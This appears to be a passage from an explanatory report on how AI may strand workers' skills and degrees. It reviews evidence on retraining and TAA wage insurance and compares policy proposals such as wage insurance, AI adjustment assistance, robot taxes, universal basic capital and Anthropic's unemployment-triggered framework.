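Retraining seems to help many people in exposed jobs. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compared people whose training was funded under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, a US federal law that funds training and job-search help, with similar people who had received only job-search help. The study covered 1.9 million periods of training between 2012 and 2024.

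Training raised the earnings of workers from highly exposed occupations by about $900 a quarter before 2020 and by $2,900 a quarter in 2022–2024. Hyman and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to moves into less exposed occupations and partly to courses in skills that complement AI.

An earlier version of the study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), reported that exposed workers who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained 29% less than those who took more general training. It also linked the gains to the years when employers needed staff most urgently, which is a reason for caution because retraining would have to work when jobs are scarce.

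The gains are weak evidence about stranded degrees. The most common exposed occupations among the trainees were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk, according to an interview in the Harvard Gazette (2025). The $2,900 a quarter is also the difference in earnings between trainees and similar people without training, so it doesn't show whether anyone returned to their previous earnings.

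*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) reports bleaker results for the same program, based on more than 23 million participation records from 2017 to 2023. Participants rarely moved into work less exposed to automation, and many returned to their old field. Their pay often rose, but perhaps only because it was recovering from a recent low point anyway. The two studies are compatible because only a very small share of participants in the larger one received formal retraining, so training may work well for those few even if the program as a whole changes little.

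The 1.9 million periods of training come to about 146,000 a year, which is small compared with the possible need. At that rate, it would take about 42 years to train each of Manning and Aguirre's 6.1 million vulnerable workers once.

AI can also strand an investment in retraining. If a year of retraining costs $55,000, including lost pay, it has to raise earnings by about $4,000 a year to break even when the new skill keeps its value for 20 years, but by about $12,400 a year when the skill lasts only five. Hyman and colleagues found recent gains of $11,600 a year. At that rate, the year of retraining would take a little over five years to pay for itself, although a shorter course would take less time.

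## Who bears the loss, and how it could be shared

When a skill loses its value and retraining doesn't restore it, most of the loss falls on the person who paid for the skill. In the degree example, a fall of $20,000 a year in pay with 35 working years left is equivalent to losing about $373,000 on the day it happens. If taxes take a quarter of a graduate's extra pay, the government loses about $93,000 of that in revenue and the graduate bears the other $280,000.

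A graduate can't buy insurance against a loss of that size, as a homeowner would. In Noema's *How The ‘AI Job Shock’ Will Differ From The ‘China Trade Shock’*, Autor calls most people "unhedged" because human capital is all they have.

### Why nobody sells the insurance

One reason is that people buying insurance know their own prospects better than the sellers do. Suppose an investor offers students cash for college in return for a share of their later income. This works like insurance, because those who earn little repay little. Three students would repay $5,000, $10,000 and $15,000, and each has a good idea of the amount. If the investor offers all of them the average, $10,000, the student who would repay $15,000 turns it down. The other two would repay $7,500 on average, so the investor has to cut the offer to $7,500. The $10,000 student then leaves too, and only the student with the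 worst prospects remains.

In *Opportunity Unraveled*, Herbst and Hendren (2024) found that American students know much more about their future earnings and their chances of repaying a loan than an investor could learn from their records. They estimate that an investor would have to collect $1.64 from a typical student for every $1 of financing to cover the cost of those who sign up because they expect to earn little. Students won't accept those terms, so the market doesn't form. Taxes avoid this problem because nobody can opt out of them.

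Insurance also weakens the incentive to adapt. If a policy replaced the full $20,000 a year in lost earnings, a graduate who retrained for a job paying $15,000 more would lose $15,000 in benefits and be no better off. So a workable policy has to cover only part of the loss.

The losses could also arrive together, which would make them harder to insure. A fire insurer can pay for the few houses that burn each year out of the premiums on all the others. If AI caused a million graduates at once to lose as much as the one in the example, covering their losses in full would cost $373 billion.

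Private information may be less of a problem for insurance against AI than for insurance against a college degree not paying off. Translators know more than an insurer about their own talent, but hardly more about how the next AI model will affect the price of translation. A policy that paid out when average pay in an occupation fell, whatever happened to the individual policyholder, would also preserve the incentive to retrain. But everyone in the occupation would still claim at the same time.

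### Assets that pay off if machines take most jobs

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a way to set the money aside in advance. His plan first defines an event, such as the share of people in the labor force falling from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years, before a fixed date. A fund then splits ordinary investments, such as global stock, bond and property funds, into two claims each. The holder of one claim gets the investment if the event happens, and the holder of the other gets it if the event doesn't happen.

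Workers buy the claims that pay off if the jobs disappear. Investors who think this is unlikely buy the other claims, and if they are right, they earn more than they would have on the plain investment. Since the two claims always add up to one whole investment, the fund can pay every worker at the same time.

Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1% annual risk of loss would cost about $300 a year, but the payout would replace only one year's wages. To replace 35 years of wages, a worker would need about $560,000 invested at 4% interest. Insurance for that amount would cost about $5,600 a year, nearly a fifth of the worker's wages. People who have just paid for a degree have the most to lose, and they probably have the least money to spend on insurance.

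Regulations may also prevent firms from selling these claims to workers, and Hanson has not yet persuaded anyone to pursue the plan. Some critics say money won't protect people if mass unemployment damages society as a whole. Hanson replies that the damage will be smaller if more people have insurance.

For stranded skills, the main weakness of these claims is that they would pay nothing if earnings for lawyers or programmers collapsed while most of the population still had work. A fund could issue claims tied to earnings in a single occupation, but it would have to find investors for hundreds of small markets.

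### Wage insurance

Wage insurance replaces part of the pay gap when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. The United States offered it under Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program that ran from 1962 to 2022 for people who lost their jobs because of foreign competition. Starting in 2009, the permanent version of this wage insurance paid workers aged 50 or over up to half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years. For most of the program's remaining years, a worker could receive no more than $10,000 in total, and the new job could pay no more than $50,000 a year. Someone whose pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 received $5,000 a year.

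Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, used records on 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms to compare people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50. Disability insurance rules also become more generous at 50, which could distort the comparison, so they subtracted the change at that age among workers whose firms had been denied Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA).

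Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job in the first two years, although the difference disappeared after four years. Over those four years, they earned about $18,000 more, not counting the insurance payments, than workers just too young to qualify, who earned about $68,600. The gain came mainly from returning to work about three months sooner. Eligible workers didn't end up in worse jobs, but they were no more likely to move to a different industry. The program paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits.

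Trials in Canada and Germany had weaker results, perhaps because of their rules. Canada required people to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, a deadline that more than 40% of the eligible Americans who found work would have missed. Germany required people to apply before starting a new job. Few people took part in either program.

The American results may not hold for a much larger program. Fewer than 0.3% of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible, and employers didn't know who they were. Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), a summary by the same economists, warns that employers might offer lower wages if they knew that many applicants would receive a subsidy.

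For the graduate in the example, half the gap would be $10,000 a year for two years, or about 5% of the $373,000 loss. TAA's limit would reduce that to less than 3%, and at 27 the graduate would have been too young to qualify.

Wage insurance does better at the narrower task of making the degree pay for itself. The graduate never recovers about $55,400 of the degree's cost, valued at the time wages fall. Two years of payments would cover about a third of that, and between six and seven years would cover all of it.

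But wage insurance doesn't cover some of the people AI seems to affect first. Workers who keep their jobs at lower pay can't claim it because they weren't laid off, and new graduates who can't find work have no earlier wage to insure.

### Who would pay, and for what

Several proposals for AI borrow from Trade Adjustment Assistance. *Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) proposes an AI Adjustment Insurance that would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* (Manning, 2025) calls for the US government to explore automation adjustment assistance, a program for high-risk occupations that could expand as evidence of job losses came in.

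Both proposals need a way to tell which workers AI has displaced. In the podcast interview *Ioana Marinescu on Insuring Workers*, Marinescu suggests checking whether a worker's occupation is highly exposed to AI and whether the firm has recently invested in it. She accepts that officials would wrongly include some people and exclude others. TAA's investigators had a similar problem. Although they could subpoena company records, they still had to use considerable discretion to separate the effects of trade from those of automation.

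The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* objects to targeted aid because nobody knows which workers will need help. About ten years ago, Hinton suggested that people should stop training as radiologists, yet radiology jobs are now more popular than ever. A subsidy for displaced radiologists would therefore have been a mistake. The article favors repairing ordinary unemployment insurance, which covers job losses whatever the cause.

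That would help people while they look for work. But unemployment benefits stop when a person takes a new job, and a worker with stranded skills may earn less for decades. Autor and Thompson would add wage insurance to the unemployment system for anyone who loses a job involuntarily. This seems the better design for stranded skills because it pays people who have taken lower-paid work and doesn't require proof that AI was responsible.

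Autor and Thompson also propose universal basic capital, which would give every person a meaningful stake in productive assets from birth. If AI made capital more valuable and labor less so, people's gains from these assets would offset their lost earnings. But even if governments started now with recent and future births, ownership would take decades to spread, too late for most people who already have degrees.

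Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude AI models, links its proposals to the unemployment rate:

- At about 5%, it recommends wage insurance and capital accounts that people could draw on for retraining.
- At about 10%, it would extend unemployment benefits automatically and support new workers who can't find a first job.
- Above historical peaks, it would replace income for much of the workforce, with payments gradually moving toward the same minimum for everyone.

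Equal payments may be the fairest use of the money when people are out of work for years. But they would no longer compensate anyone for the value of a lost skill, because a former surgeon and a former cashier would receive the same amount.

Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* criticizes the use of the unemployment rate as the trigger. Firms may respond to AI by hiring fewer people, and some of those affected would never enter the labor force, so the rate would rise late and miss part of the harm. Anthropic also recommends watching wages and labor force participation. Windfall Trust also points out that the government would end up paying. Anthropic says it is willing to pay its fair share but does not endorse a particular tax.

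| Proposal | What triggers payment | Who pays | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Adjustment Insurance (Marinescu) | A layoff due to AI | Government | Unemployment, retraining and part of a pay cut |
| Automation adjustment assistance (Manning) | Automation in a high-risk occupation | Not specified | Targeted support, partly modeled on TAA |
| Three-tier framework (Anthropic) | Mainly the unemployment rate | Government, perhaps with new taxes on AI use | Part of a pay cut at first, basic income support later |
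| Wage insurance (Autor and Thompson) | Any involuntary layoff followed by a lower-paid job | The unemployment insurance system | Part of a pay cut for a limited time |
| Universal basic capital (Autor and Thompson) | Birth | Public funds or large companies, depending on the design | A share of the returns on capital |
| Stronger unemployment insurance (The Argument) | Job loss from any cause | The unemployment insurance system | Part of lost pay until the next job |

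None of these proposals bases payments on what a person's education cost. According to Windfall Trust, *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) recommends combining two of these ideas: a limited, modernized TAA and government purchases of shares.

### Slowing automation down

Governments could also try to delay the loss. If the 80% fall in the premium came eight years after graduation instead of five, the graduate in the example would just recover the cost of the degree. But the delay would not help someone who graduated three years later with the same degree.

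*Should Robots Be Taxed?*, by the economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, models an older generation that chose its skills before robots became cheap and can't switch, and a younger one that can still choose other skills. The best policy in the model is to tax robots while the older workers are in the labor force, to support their pay, and to drop the tax once they retire. After that, the tax would only reduce output and encourage young people to learn skills that robots can replace.

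A modest robot tax would probably cost little. If firms buy 2% fewer robots for every 1% rise in price, a 5% tax would reduce purchases by 10%. The robots firms no longer bought would have been worth on average about 2.5% more than they cost, so the loss would be about 25 cents for every $100 that firms would have spent on robots without the tax. This rough estimate leaves out any effect on innovation, which could be larger. The policy also depends on young people knowing which skills are safe, and AI makes that harder to predict.

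Beraja and Zorzi argue in *Inefficient Automation* (2025) that automation can be too fast even if the government has no wish to reduce inequality. Displaced workers lose income while they look for other work, and many can't borrow against later earnings. Money now is therefore worth more to them than market interest rates reflect, but firms ignore this when they decide how fast to automate. The argument is weaker if the government can support those workers directly.

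A substantial slowdown would be expensive. If AI were about to raise annual output by 1%, a policy that delayed the gain by two years would cost 2% of one year's output. In a $30 trillion economy, that is $600 billion, enough to fully compensate about 1.6 million people who each lost $373,000. Compensation would therefore often cost less than delay, provided the government could identify the right people and was willing to pay them.

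Anthropic would support government rules and incentives to manage the pace of displacement if disruption reached the level of its second tier. It insists that these measures apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed alone would lose business to its competitors.

### If all labor loses value

Korinek points out that insurance tied to work fails if AI lowers the value of all labor. Wage insurance helps people move to their next job, but in that case the next job would pay very little or wouldn't exist. He therefore argues for income that doesn't depend on work, funded by the gains from AI.

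The share this would take depends on growth. Autor and Thompson put labor's share of output in industrial economies at roughly 60%. If wages disappeared while output doubled, replacing them would take 30% of the new output, or 60% of the gain. If output grew tenfold, those figures would fall to 6% and about 7%.

The losses may also come before the growth. Andrey Fradkin, one of the hosts who interviewed Marinescu, gives an example in which AI adds half a percentage point to growth each year. After five years, output would be about 2.5% higher, and the entire gain would be enough to replace the pay of only about 4% of workers.

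Marinescu's Digital Dividend would start small for this reason. A low sales tax on digital companies would go into a fund, and everyone would receive cash from its returns. The government could raise the tax and the payments if jobs became permanently scarce. Marinescu says the tax might also slow the spread of AI slightly, which she considers useful while workers adjust. Her other interviewer, Seth Benzell, doubts that it would raise much money, because digital companies can move and customers can hide their location.

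Governments would need a new source of revenue, since they tax labor more heavily than capital. Anthropic notes that as income shifts from workers to owners, tax revenue shrinks relative to the economy while more people need support. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) assess several alternatives, including taxes on robots, taxes on computing power, and "windfall clauses", under which companies promise to share exceptionally large profits.

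Marinescu thinks governments should commit to a plan early, while people still don't know whether they will win or lose from AI, because the winners may refuse to share once they are rich. Such programs can remain small even after a government has accepted the principle. In 2021, TAA spent $441 million on 21,286 people, or about $20,700 each. Giving the same support to the 6.1 million workers whom Manning and Aguirre consider most vulnerable would cost about $126 billion.

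Autor and Thompson worry that political support for redistribution would weaken, because American politics treats working-age adults without jobs as less deserving. They prefer ownership to annual transfers partly because ownership depends less on continuing political support. They acknowledge that their proposals would do nothing for most of the world's workers, who face the same risk in countries with much weaker safety nets.
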